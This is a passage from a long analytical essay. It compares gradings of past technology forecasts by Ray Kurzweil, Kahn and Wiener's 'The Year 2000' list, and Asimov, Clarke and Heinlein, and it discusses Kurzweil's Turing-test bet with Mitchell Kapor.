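| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions | 7% | – |

Kurzweil produced his earlier count of 108 predictions in reply to a blogger, Michael Anissimov, who had listed seven predictions for 2009 that looked wrong. A few months later, Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for the same year in the same book. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that a prediction was only a few years away, which he thought fair because the book makes its predictions by decade.

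Armstrong's volunteers in 2013 used a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Only one of the nine judged all 172 statements. Averaging by person instead of by verdict made little difference, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*, so the result doesn't depend on the volunteers who judged the most statements. The second group came from Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for good works. Both groups could not decide on slightly more than a tenth of the statements.

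For the 2020 exercise, Armstrong sent out the statements in random order. He told assessors to judge the world as it was in 2019, ignore the pandemic, and give no extra credit for bold predictions. Just over half of the 3,078 verdicts he received were a plain "false". Everyone agreed on five statements, judging all five "false". Armstrong noticed that Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality had hurt his results in particular.

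Luu started with the 86% figure, which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had repeated in an article that linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu recovered the list as it stood when Diamandis wrote and graded it alone. The 7% is based on different statements, drawn from several books and with various dates, so it can't be compared directly with the 86%. The 2013 volunteers provide a much closer check because they judged predictions from the same book and for the same year as Kurzweil did.

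Even so, they came out at half his figure or less. A few sample statements show how.

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves, and hearing aids contain processors. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, replied to this sort of defence in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, where he was willing to call all those things computers. But Kurzweil also predicted in the same passage that a typical person would have at least a dozen networked computers on and around the body, which hardly anyone had in 2009. The clothing remark can pass on its own, but a judge who reads it as part of a picture of daily life will probably fail it.

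The word "commonly" also makes it hard to judge Kurzweil's prediction about three-dimensional chips, which have circuits stacked in layers. He says in an essay that they were in common use by 2009, chiefly in image sensors. But in the same essay he quotes a forecast that chips made by the leading stacking method would reach 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. A commenter on Armstrong's exercise suggested that Kurzweil calls a thing common once it is on sale, regardless of its price or how few people own it.

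Kurzweil's standard is even looser when a prediction contains no such word. He predicted displays that project images straight onto the eye, and he counts this as correct because some army units had them. He points out that he never said they would be common. Kott and Perconti judged forecasts of military technology about as leniently, but they announced their rule and applied it to every statement, whereas Kurzweil decides what his words meant one prediction at a time, after seeing the outcome.

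Kurzweil is right in some of these disputes. One critic marked "most portable computers will not have keyboards" as false. Kurzweil answered that phones, cameras and music players are portable computers, and the touchscreen phone soon made his reading the natural one. He is also right that critics who pick out five or seven failures prove little. Volunteers may not know what is already on sale, which would lower his score unfairly, but they would have to be unaware of a great deal to account for the difference between 86% and 30%.

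None of the scores accounts for how difficult each prediction was. Admirers often cite Kurzweil's prediction, published in 1990, that portable computers would connect wirelessly to worldwide networks of libraries and databases early in the next century. Rennie points out that by 1987 the French were using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 was better, because it named a measurable event and a date. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

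### Wrong or merely late

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he gets the future right and the dates wrong. All the predictions in this table were false, or at best arguable, on the dates he gave. Seven years have passed since 2019, which is long enough to start separating the *late* predictions, which came true after their date, from the *wrong* ones, where events went differently.

| Prediction for 2019 | Position in late 2026 | Result |
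|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and genetic algorithms take up most of the world's computing | Neural networks probably do, by number of operations; genetic algorithms are marginal | Late |
| People routinely use machine translation in conversation | Ordinary phones and earbuds translate live speech | Late |
| People begin to have relationships with software companions | Millions of people use them | Late |
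| Deaf people read what others are saying on their glasses | Such glasses are on sale, but few deaf people wear them | Partly late |
| Cars drive themselves on most major roads | Driverless taxis work in a number of cities; people drive nearly all other cars | Still false |
| Electronic memory has completely replaced spinning disks | True of most new laptops; data centres still buy hard disks in bulk | Still false |
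| Virtual reality with convincing touch for the whole body is widely available | Headsets serve the eyes and ears, and most people don't own one | Still false |
| Lattices of carbon nanotubes are a common form of computer circuit | Laboratories have built nanotube chips; the industry still uses silicon | Wrong |
| Most meetings and most lessons take place at a distance | Lockdowns made this true in many places in 2020, and then people went back | Wrong |

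These nine predictions are a selection, so they don't yield a new hit rate. They fit another *Assessing Kurzweil* commenter's observation that his software predictions do much better than those about hardware and biology. All the predictions that clearly came true late are about software. A program can reach a billion phones in a few months, while a new material needs factories and a new kind of car has to share the road with the old ones.

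Some of the late predictions, such as live translation, would count as correct under Mullins's 30% rule, which would give a twenty-year forecast made in 1999 until 2025 to come true. Nanotube circuits would still fail. So part of the gap between Kurzweil's reputation among his admirers and the score Armstrong's volunteers gave him depends on whether his forecasts are allowed six extra years.

But credit for late predictions needs a limit, because most of Kurzweil's statements describe things that stay true once they become true. His score is therefore almost bound to rise as the years pass, as would the score of anyone who predicted a lot of new technology. Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 list again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is ten years early, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he expects. The results in the table don't look much like either pattern. Lateness is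 also a more serious fault in Kurzweil than in Toffler, because Kurzweil took up forecasting to get the timing right. Rennie remarks that anyone who had built a business around the self-driving cars or translating telephones Kurzweil predicted for 2009 could have been in trouble.

Kurzweil was broadly right about the direction chips would take after Moore's law, but he favoured the wrong material. In 2001 he wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistor parts would be a few atoms wide, and that a new method would take over. He later named three-dimensional molecular computing as that method, with nanotubes as the best bet. Chip makers did slow down and did start building upwards, above all in memory, but they stacked silicon. The extra computing for AI came mostly from graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once, and from companies buying enormous numbers of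 them.

In 2005 Kurzweil made a bolder claim about materials, that manufacturing devices in the 2020s would be able to make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. The prediction has three years left, but no such device exists and no laboratory seems close to building one.

Kurzweil's predictions have been weakest in biology. He says the law covers only information technologies, and that medicine came under it once scientists could read the genome. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell much as he expected, from about $100 million in 2001 to several hundred dollars by the early 2020s. Health did not improve at the same pace. It still takes years to find out whether a drug keeps people alive, even though a laboratory can read a genome in a day.

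His forecasts about lifespan are the clearest example. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years science would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, a point enthusiasts call longevity escape velocity. He based this on a current gain of "almost a half a year" annually, but by Luu's count the American figure was about 0.2 years. In 2016 he gave the date as 2029. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reported that by July 2026 it was 2032, and found scientists interested but far from convinced. The date moved 18 years later between 2001 and 2016, but only three years later over the next ten. American life expectancy was about 77 in 2000 and about 79 in 2024. The 2001 forecast failed in 2011, and the later dates are new forecasts.

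His weight-loss prediction is harder to classify. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without getting fat. Kurzweil answered that such drugs would be available in five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved this in mice by blocking a gene in fat cells. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, several years after Kurzweil's deadline and several decades before Watson's, but it works by making people want less food. If the prediction is judged only on treating obesity, Kurzweil was late but closer than Watson, though he was wrong about the gene-blocking method.

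### 2029, 2045 and the bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's best-known forecasts are that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the Singularity will come by 2045. History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 1990 he expected computers to pass the Turing test around 2020. By 2002 he was betting on 2029, and he has kept that date since. He still held to both dates in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

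The definitions have been less steady. One version, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), is that an AI in 2029 will "do everything that any human being can do". That requires much more than passing for human in a typed conversation, and if it includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, it is also a forecast about robots. For 2045, the same source quotes him as saying that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. The Hungarian report puts the figure at a million. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

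Kurzweil's prediction of a merger has also become easier to satisfy. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he answered a question about joining brains to machines by saying that putting language and purpose into a machine has "already been done" and is a way of expanding who we are. On that reading, the fifth epoch has begun even though no one has nanobots in their brain.

In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026), who reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* when it came out, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away. Whatever its merits as a forecast, the comparison misdescribes Kurzweil, who has kept his date for the Singularity at 2045 since 2005. Of his large claims, the 2029 date has held up best. AI systems in 2026 do a great deal of expert intellectual work, which most people in 1999 would have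 found very surprising.

Kurzweil expected engineers to scan the brain in ever finer detail and copy what they found. Language models came instead from training neural networks, which borrow only loosely from the brain, on huge amounts of text. His argument about computing power has held up better. Neural networks had been around for decades, and they began to work well when computing became cheap enough, around 2010. The expanding.mind summary lists this point among those in his 2024 book. If machines match people by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date and the importance of computing per dollar, but mostly wrong about the software.

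He has also put his Turing test forecast in a form that someone else can judge. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked 20,000 dollars on whether a computer would pass the test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet against it, arguing that a machine without a body or a human life behind it would give itself away. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation runs the bet.

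The terms, in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are much stricter than most versions of the test. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one in the middle, picks three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each of the three people, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial, and each session has at least three trials. The computer must meet two conditions:

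- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the people.

The second condition is demanding because a machine that seemed only barely plausible would fail it. The rules don't specify how many of the trials a computer has to win. They do bar judges and contestants from having any help from machine intelligence, whether inside or outside their heads, which few people worried about in 2002.

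When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil tried it, found it poor and published the transcript. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) adds that he expected a long run of dubious claims before a real one. Better evidence arrived in 2025, when the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat with a person and a language model at the same time. After five minutes, the judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. That result would have met the standard of many older versions of the test. A two-hour test with a determined questioner would be harder, since it leaves time to probe for a consistent life story and to try the tricks that trip up language models.

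The bet is still open, and the final session is due in 2029. In late 2025, 525 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass under the bet's terms before 2030, on a question written by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In July 2025, traders on the Manifold prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put the chance at 60%. That market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation declares Kurzweil the winner, so its traders also had to allow for the committee and its procedures. Both figures make Kurzweil the favourite, although Rennie reported in 2010 that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought his timetable highly unrealistic.

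## Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener described long-run trends leading to a new kind of society and separately listed a hundred technical innovations they expected by the end of the century. Kurzweil, by contrast, scattered his dated predictions through the same books that describe his epochs. Because every item on Kahn and Wiener's list has the same deadline, graders could assess the whole list instead of choosing which remarks to count as predictions.

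Kahn first became known as a nuclear strategist at RAND, originally the research arm of the US Air Force. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank where Wiener also worked. In 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a Commission on the Year 2000 under the sociologist Daniel Bell. The commission asked Kahn to compile likely and possible developments as a starting point for its members. One of Kahn's biographers later called the resulting book the most important work in futurology.

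### Thirteen trends and the next society

The stage theory is easiest to follow in *The Next Thirty-Three Years*, the short version that Kahn and Wiener (1967) wrote for the journal *Daedalus*. They start from a "multifold trend" in Western society with thirteen strands, most of them centuries old. These include industrialisation, population growth, the move out of farming, the spread of education, an increasingly worldly culture, a growing capacity for mass destruction and an accelerating pace of change. Kahn and Wiener thought all thirteen were very likely to continue until 2000, though some might level off later.

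They also sorted countries into five stages by yearly income per head. Preindustrial countries had $50 to $200, industrial ones $600 to about $1,500, and the mass-consumption societies of the 1960s somewhat more. The next stage, which they called postindustrial after Bell, would begin at around $4,000. Most people in such a society would provide services, many of them to other service workers. Business would no longer be the main source of innovation, everyone would have a minimum income, and people would care less about work and getting ahead.

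The hundred innovations appear under science and technology, one of the thirteen strands. They are narrow forecasts in that they share a date, but few contain a number. Two that do are battery-powered televisions for under $20 and black-and-white copies for under a cent a page. The least specific, such as "new techniques in adult education" and "greater use of underground buildings", could hardly fail.

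### Albright's panel

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the procedure. Each judge worked independently and gave every item a mark from 1 to 5:

1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that had come true.
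2. "Okay": a good prediction that had come true.
3. "Not Yet": something that might still happen.
4. "Oops": simply wrong.
5. "What?": short for "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight marks and counted an item as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the items passed.

Two of the four best-rated items were the pervasive use of computers in business and cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and offices. Two of the four worst-rated were human hibernation lasting months or years and nuclear explosives for work such as excavation and mining. The Soviet Union had set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes by 1988, so the judges presumably took that item to mean more routine use.

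The marking scale combines whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was, so averaging the judges' marks can produce odd results. If seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the item fails. If four say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and the item passes, although half the judges think it hasn't happened. Muehlhauser notes that averaging ranks like these is technically improper but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

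A second grading supports that guess. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston who knew Albright, was surprised by the low figure because he and his colleagues had scored about 67% on their own forecasts. He graded the hundred items, trying to be strict, and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close. He already knew Albright's result, so his grading is a check on Albright's rather than an independent estimate.

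Several items that were false in 2000 have come true since. SpaceX first reused a rocket booster in 2017, effective drugs for weight control arrived in 2021, and people now use computers as a "general intellectual collaborator", in Kahn and Wiener's phrase. All of these came too late even under Mullins's 30% rule, which extends a 33-year forecast by about ten years. Weather control, undersea colonies and artificial moons to light the night seem little closer than they were in 1967.

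### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright also sorted the items into nine fields, which Bell Labs' summary of the study (2002) lists as computers and communication, materials, defence, aerospace, health, biotechnology and agriculture, the environment, lifestyle, and infrastructure and transport. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. No other field did better than about 50%, and most must have done worse. By a rough count, fifteen to twenty of the hundred items concern computers or communication, and since the overall score was 45%, the rest must have averaged less than 40%.

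Albright's explanation is that computing and communications technology had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and that anyone could see this in 1967. Gordon Moore had published the observation behind Moore's law two years earlier. A forecaster who expected the trend to continue could infer that uses too expensive for most people in 1967 would become ordinary. Albright adds that the trend lasts because falling costs make it cheaper to experiment, so more people learn the technology and contribute improvements, which reduce costs further.

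The reason matters because a trend can look steady and then stop. Aircraft had been getting faster for decades by 1967, and Kahn and Wiener expected giant supersonic jets. But each faster generation cost more to develop, and only a few companies and governments could afford to try, so aviation had no loop like the one Albright describes. Someone applying his test in 1967 might have trusted the computing trend more than the aviation trend.

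If Albright is right, steady trends outside computing should also have produced good forecasts. In the same issue of *Daedalus*, which printed some of the commission's discussions, the oceanographer Roger Revelle observed, for example, that carbon dioxide in the air was increasing by about a quarter of a per cent a year. Extrapolating, he said that by 2000 there would be about 25% more of it than in 1900, which was almost exactly right. He attributed the trend to the growing use of fuel. He was much less certain about the effect on climate, for which he gave a range from a few tenths of a degree to three or four degrees.

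There are two reasons for caution about the 80%. First, Albright found his explanation after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other lists, although Kott and Perconti's Army judges gave it some support by finding a similar gap in military forecasts. Second, the computing items may have been easier. Large companies already relied on computers in 1967, so predicting that computers would become pervasive in business was safer than predicting human hibernation. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody polled experts at the time on how likely the hundred innovations were, so neither the 80% nor the 45% has a baseline.

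Even in computing, the trend predicted what people would be able to do better than how they would do it. Kahn and Wiener expected homes and businesses to buy time on large shared computers, metered like electricity. They also listed home computers, but mainly to "run" the household, and they mentioned two-way pocket phones only as a possible extension of the pager. Many businesses rented time on shared computers in the 1970s, and many now do so through cloud services. But processors became so cheap and small that households and most offices bought their own machines.

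### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener did not give each item a probability. They wrote that for every innovation on the list one could find a "responsible opinion" that it was very likely to happen before 2000, usually long before. They added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

According to Muehlhauser, Kahn and Wiener may have meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen, or only that they considered 90 to 95 of them very likely, with a probability of perhaps 65% to 90% each. Even on the weaker reading, they should have expected at least 58 successes (65% of 90 is 58.5), so 45 is still a poor result.

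He prefers the stronger reading because the book follows its main list with two shorter ones, and Kahn and Wiener described one of them in betting terms.

| List | Items | Description | Implied chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main list | 100 | "Very likely" | Above 83% |
| Less likely but important | 25 | "Even money bets, give or take a factor of five" | 17% to 83% |
| Far-out possibilities | 10 | Kahn and Wiener believed none would happen by 2000 | Close to zero |

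Odds of five to one in favour mean a chance of five in six, or 83%. If the 25 items were less likely than everything on the main list, each item on the main list must have been more likely than that. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. He cites a review of experiments in which untrained people answered general knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty. When they said they were 90% sure, they were right 70% to 80% of the time. Kahn and Wiener were right about 45% of the time at roughly the same confidence, so their Brier score was worse than if they had always said 50%.

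The *Daedalus* article also supports Muehlhauser's reading. In it, Kahn and Wiener introduced the same hundred items as areas where innovation "will almost certainly occur". They also said that each item was important enough to make a significant change by itself, and gave examples such as rockets carrying passengers across oceans in half an hour and the widespread use of paper clothes. Although predicting some innovation in an area could be read as a much weaker claim than predicting success, a few promising experiments would not have met this description.

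The 55 misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem, because many of the hundred forecasts depended on the same assumptions, such as continued heavy spending on space and nuclear technology. If one assumption failed, all the forecasts that relied on it failed too, so Kahn and Wiener could have been unlucky about just a few large matters. But a forecaster who sees that many items share an assumption should be less sure of all of them, unless the assumption is very safe.

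Albright's study covers only the main list. Grading all three lists would show whether the innovations Kahn and Wiener called very likely happened more often than those they gave even odds.

### A framework for speculation

The book is subtitled *A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-Three Years*, and Kahn and Wiener denied that it attempted to predict "any particular aspect of the future". Bell wrote in the introduction that it was "not an exercise in prophecy". On this view, the book's purpose was to help policymakers think about a range of futures and prepare for more than one, and grading it misses that purpose.

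Kahn and Wiener built that range around a "surprise-free" projection, which extends current trends, adjusts them where theory or evidence suggests, and leaves out wars, depressions and other shocks. They then described eight variations, some with more cooperation between nations and some with more disorder. They said the central projection was unlikely to come true. Among a thousand possible futures, it might have less than a one in a hundred chance and still be more likely than any other. In an earlier essay, Kahn compared the work to describing the important horses in a race without picking the winner.

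This is a good defence of the scenarios. A planner can use a projection as a reference point even if it is very unlikely to come true, and a mismatch with the real year 2000 is not a failed prediction. The defence is much weaker for the list, where Kahn and Wiener said how much they agreed with the estimates and compared other items to bets. Muehlhauser resolves the contradiction by applying the denial only to the big scenarios, while admitting that he might be misinterpreting Kahn and Wiener and that the list was secondary to their main purpose. His reading seems the fairest, and it means that Albright's 45% is little evidence about the part of the book they cared about most.

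### How the broad forecasts fared

Nobody seems to have graded the thirteen trends the way Albright graded the innovations. In a blog post also called *The Year 2000* (2021), a reader a few chapters into the book called them a "pretty solid set of assumptions". That is mostly fair for the trends that can be measured. Between 1967 and 2000, the world's population grew, more people lived in cities and learned to read, and a smaller share worked on farms. The capacity for mass destruction is less clear, since more countries had nuclear weapons in 2000 but the world's stockpile was somewhat smaller. As with Toffler, the tempo of change has no agreed measure, but productivity in the United States grew more slowly in the 25 years after 1970 than in the 25 years before.

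The numerical projections varied more in accuracy. Kahn and Wiener expected 6.4 billion people in 2000, and noted that simply extending the trend at the time would give 7.2 billion. The actual figure was about 6.15 billion, so their forecast was 4% too high and the trend extension was 17% too high. They expected the American economy to grow to between roughly double and nearly six times its 1965 size, with their best estimate close to the top of that range, but it roughly tripled. They also expected nearly 80 million people to live in "Boswash", their name for the urban strip from Boston to Washington, where about 50 million lived in 2000.

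Kahn and Wiener recognized East Asia's potential for growth before many economists did. Fogel (2005), in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth after World War II*, recalls a widespread opinion, lasting into the 1970s, that the region's rapid growth was a fluke. Kahn and Wiener thought most of the Chinese-influenced economies outside China could sustain growth of about 8% a year. By Fogel's figures, Taiwan's economy grew 47-fold between 1950 and 1999, or about 8% a year. But Kahn and Wiener listed 10% annual growth in China among the surprises their projection excluded, and China grew at nearly that rate for the last two decades of the century.

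The political forecasts were less accurate. National Journal's *False Prophets* (1999) reports that Kahn assumed the Soviet Union would last until at least 2000 and wrote that as many as 50 nations "might have access" to nuclear weapons by the 1990s. About eight had them, though "might have access" is too vague for the forecast to count as a clear miss. *Toward the Year 2000*, a Kirkus Reviews review of the book, mentions that East Germany also survives in the book's forecasts.

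The postindustrial stage is harder to judge because the United States met only some parts of the description. Income per head in 2000 was about $7,700 in 1965 dollars, well past the $4,000 threshold, and most Americans worked in services. Kahn and Wiener could reply that they had expected the country to be about twice as rich by then, and had said that ambitious countries would enter the new stage later than others. But the role of business changed in the opposite direction from the one they described, as American companies' share of the country's research and development funding rose from about a third in the mid-1960s to about 70% in 2000.

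## Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein as forecasters

Kahn and Wiener forecast professionally, and Toffler and Kurzweil are famous largely for their forecasts. In 2022 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted evidence about people known mainly for other work. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and critics often replied that nobody can foresee anything so far ahead. The economist Tyler Cowen had posed the challenge by asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and warned against picking those who became famous by getting something big right.

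Karnofsky chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. He half remembered the phrase, searched for it and took the names that came up. Before settling on them, he looked briefly at a few of their predictions to check that they were the right kind, but he says he has not run the same exercise on other writers and left out the results.

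This selection is better than most but still somewhat biased. Clarke had proposed communications satellites in a 1945 article, and the full title of *Arthur C. Clarke*, a record in NASA's archive of technical reports, calls him "Prophet of the Space Age". Newspapers printed Asimov's predictions because readers wanted to know what he thought was coming. One commenter on Karnofsky's post added that writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous would have had less chance of becoming classics. These factors would raise the results somewhat, but nobody can estimate by how much.

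### How Arb built the list

Karnofsky hired Arb Research, a consultancy run by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, which did the work in about eight weeks. Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, roughly a third of the three writers' nonfiction. Its staff searched the text for patterns typical of predictions, also read through it, and dropped anything unrelated to technology.

Contractors helped score the hundreds of remaining statements. Each statement got 2 if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong, along with a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. Arb separated claims about what technology would be able to do from claims about its effects on the economy or culture. It also offered readers five dollars for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of their objections.

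Most of the statements had no date, so Arb usually assigned one based on the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. For example, Arb assigned a date of 1997 to Clarke's remark, from around 1960, that surgeons would one day operate on patients a world away. One reader asked why Asimov had apparently predicted in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years. Arb checked the book, found that the passage named no date earlier than 3000, and removed the prediction from the results.

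Most of this material falls between stage theory and narrow forecasting. Each statement concerns a particular technology, which makes it easier to judge than a claim about a third wave, but few give a quantity or a deadline.

### Half right, with one exception

Karnofsky counted only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. His hit rate is the number of correct predictions divided by the total of correct and incorrect ones, excluding the middle category. The table also shows the rate with the middle category counted as misses, and splits the predictions by difficulty, with those rated 4 or 5 classed as "hard".

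| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 23 | 129 | 19 |
| Wrong | 29 | 148 | 41 |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |
| Hit rate without the middle category | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Hit rate with the middle category as misses | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Hard predictions right | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Other predictions right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 115 of 253 (45%) | 18 of 43 (42%) |

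Two of the hits date from 1964. Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read from books, as well as to see the person they were calling. Clarke expected that within perhaps fifty years people could contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were, and could do business from Bali as easily as from London. He thought satellites would make this possible, which was only partly right, because it came about mostly through mobile networks and undersea cables.

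Some predictions did not come true. Asimov expected ground vehicles in 2014 to increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke imagined huge factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century.

On the easier predictions, the three writers were right 42% to 45% of the time. Heinlein did worse overall almost entirely because he got only one of his 17 hard predictions right. Chance could not plausibly explain so large a gap if the predictions were independent, but many of his bold claims were about space travel and may have failed together, as Kahn and Wiener's did. Karnofsky also thought that many of Heinlein's correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would still be no time travel.

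Asimov's and Clarke's hard predictions came true slightly more often than their others. Perhaps both men forecast best when they went beyond the obvious. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, since a forecaster with a true hit rate anywhere between about 26% and 70% could plausibly get 10 out of 21. Hindsight may also have biased the difficulty marks, since the top of the scale is "prescient" and graders who know the outcome may be inclined to give high marks to predictions that came true. A prediction could get a 4 just for being "oddly detailed". Arb at some point lowered Clarke's prediction about instant contact from hard to 3, but Karnofsky still thinks it was more impressive than any of the hits that kept a 4.

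Karnofsky called Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. He thought the three together were "mediocre", but nowhere near hopeless. He admitted that he had no benchmark for "fine" and had to rely on his own judgement of the predictions. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, similarly wrote that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". A hit rate near one half is far better than random guessing would achieve, because most detailed descriptions of a technology fifty years away turn out false.

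### The dispute over the scores

Luu agreed that the three writers did considerably better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list, even after stricter marking, and approved of the way Arb reviewed its answers and paid for corrections. Luu and Arb disagree about how much better the writers did and whether their record was "fine".

One objection is that Karnofsky's hit rates leave out near misses, which Luu thinks should count as misses. Arb put near misses and truly ambiguous statements in the same category, so the hit rate under Luu's rule must lie between the two rates in the table. For Asimov, those are 35% and 44%.

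Luu also objects that many statements marked "unambiguously right" weren't predictions. In one, the writer only asks a string of questions, such as whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting. In others, the writer says that something "may well" happen, or that a trend already under way will become more important. Arb's data collector largely conceded the general point, writing that most entries were extremely far from the cleanly worded questions forecasters use today. Arb's notes on Clarke support this. Clarke wrote that "we should start worrying about a higher level of values" now that the military was paying for robots, and Arb gave the sentence full marks with the comment "almost too vague to mean anything".

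Vague statements are easier to mark right than wrong, so including them raises the hit rate. Nobody has regraded the whole list under Luu's rules, but if a strict grader threw out a third of Clarke's 129 hits as too vague and kept all the misses, Clarke's hit rate would fall from 47% to 37%.

In 1949, Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb originally marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots and an American airborne command post. A commenter objected that Heinlein had meant active control of every plane by a central computer. Arb's data collector agreed, said the team had already caught the mistake but had corrected it in the wrong copy of the data, and proposed "ambiguous". The commenter thought the prediction was a complete miss.

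The commenter has the stronger case. Human controllers direct air traffic and pilots carry out their instructions, although aircraft fly themselves for long stretches. Heinlein wrote in 1980 that someone ought to build the fully automated system, so he evidently didn't think it existed. Giant Freakin Robot's *Did Robert Heinlein’s Predictions For The Year 2000 Pan Out?*, an independent grading of the same list, grades the prediction "Not yet".

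In the second case, the same commenter thought Arb had been too harsh in marking a Heinlein prediction wrong. Heinlein had written that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years from then and was "breathing down our necks". This looks like an excellent prediction, since Sputnik went up eight years later and Yuri Gagarin twelve. The data collector replied with the preceding passage, in which a married couple discuss Aunt Jane's life on the Moon and whether they will retire there too. Heinlein meant space travel for ordinary people. After finding the text in a book at home, the commenter accepted that the context changed the meaning considerably, but still argued for a more literal reading of another line about travel between the planets.

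Arb's reading is more faithful, but a grader who saw only the sentence in the spreadsheet would reasonably have given it full marks. Heinlein's total includes 60 decided predictions, so moving one from wrong to right changes his rate by less than two percentage points. The bigger worry is that graders would differ on many such choices.

Arb's Clarke data has the same problem. One sentence in a 1986 book about life in 2019 lists the jobs that robots will do. Arb split it into at least five predictions, marking four right and only the "cybernetic companions" wrong. Its evidence for robots in heavy construction is an article about a Japanese company testing them on a dam. Its evidence for robot crime fighters is a bomb-carrying police robot that killed a gunman in Dallas in 2016, along with some robot police dogs. Yet Arb marked Clarke's prediction about long-distance surgery wrong because such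 operations were "rare and dodgy". If a trial on one dam is enough for construction robots, a few remote operations should have earned the surgery prediction at least partial credit.

Some marks look wrong by any standard. Arb marked as wrong the prediction that large-scale aquaculture would help feed a growing population by 2019, when fish farms were already producing close to half of the world's fish and other aquatic animals. It gave full marks, and a difficulty of 4, to a statement that there would be no tangible progress in space exploration from 1973 to 1993, a period that included two landings on Mars, the first reusable spacecraft and a probe's visit to Neptune. The second mistake doesn't affect Karnofsky's totals, because the prediction was for only seven years ahead.

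Readers disagreed about these writers long before Arb. In 1997 Justin Rye judged Heinlein's predictions for 2000 laughably inaccurate. The novelist John C. Wright later reviewed the same list in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions* and found them "both bold and accurate" on the whole. Gizmodo's discussion of Asimov's 1964 article suggests that people's verdicts on him depend a good deal on whether they are fans. Arb's fixed scale and published reasons improve on this because they let outsiders find mistakes, though they can't make the original predictions any clearer.

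### Language models as graders

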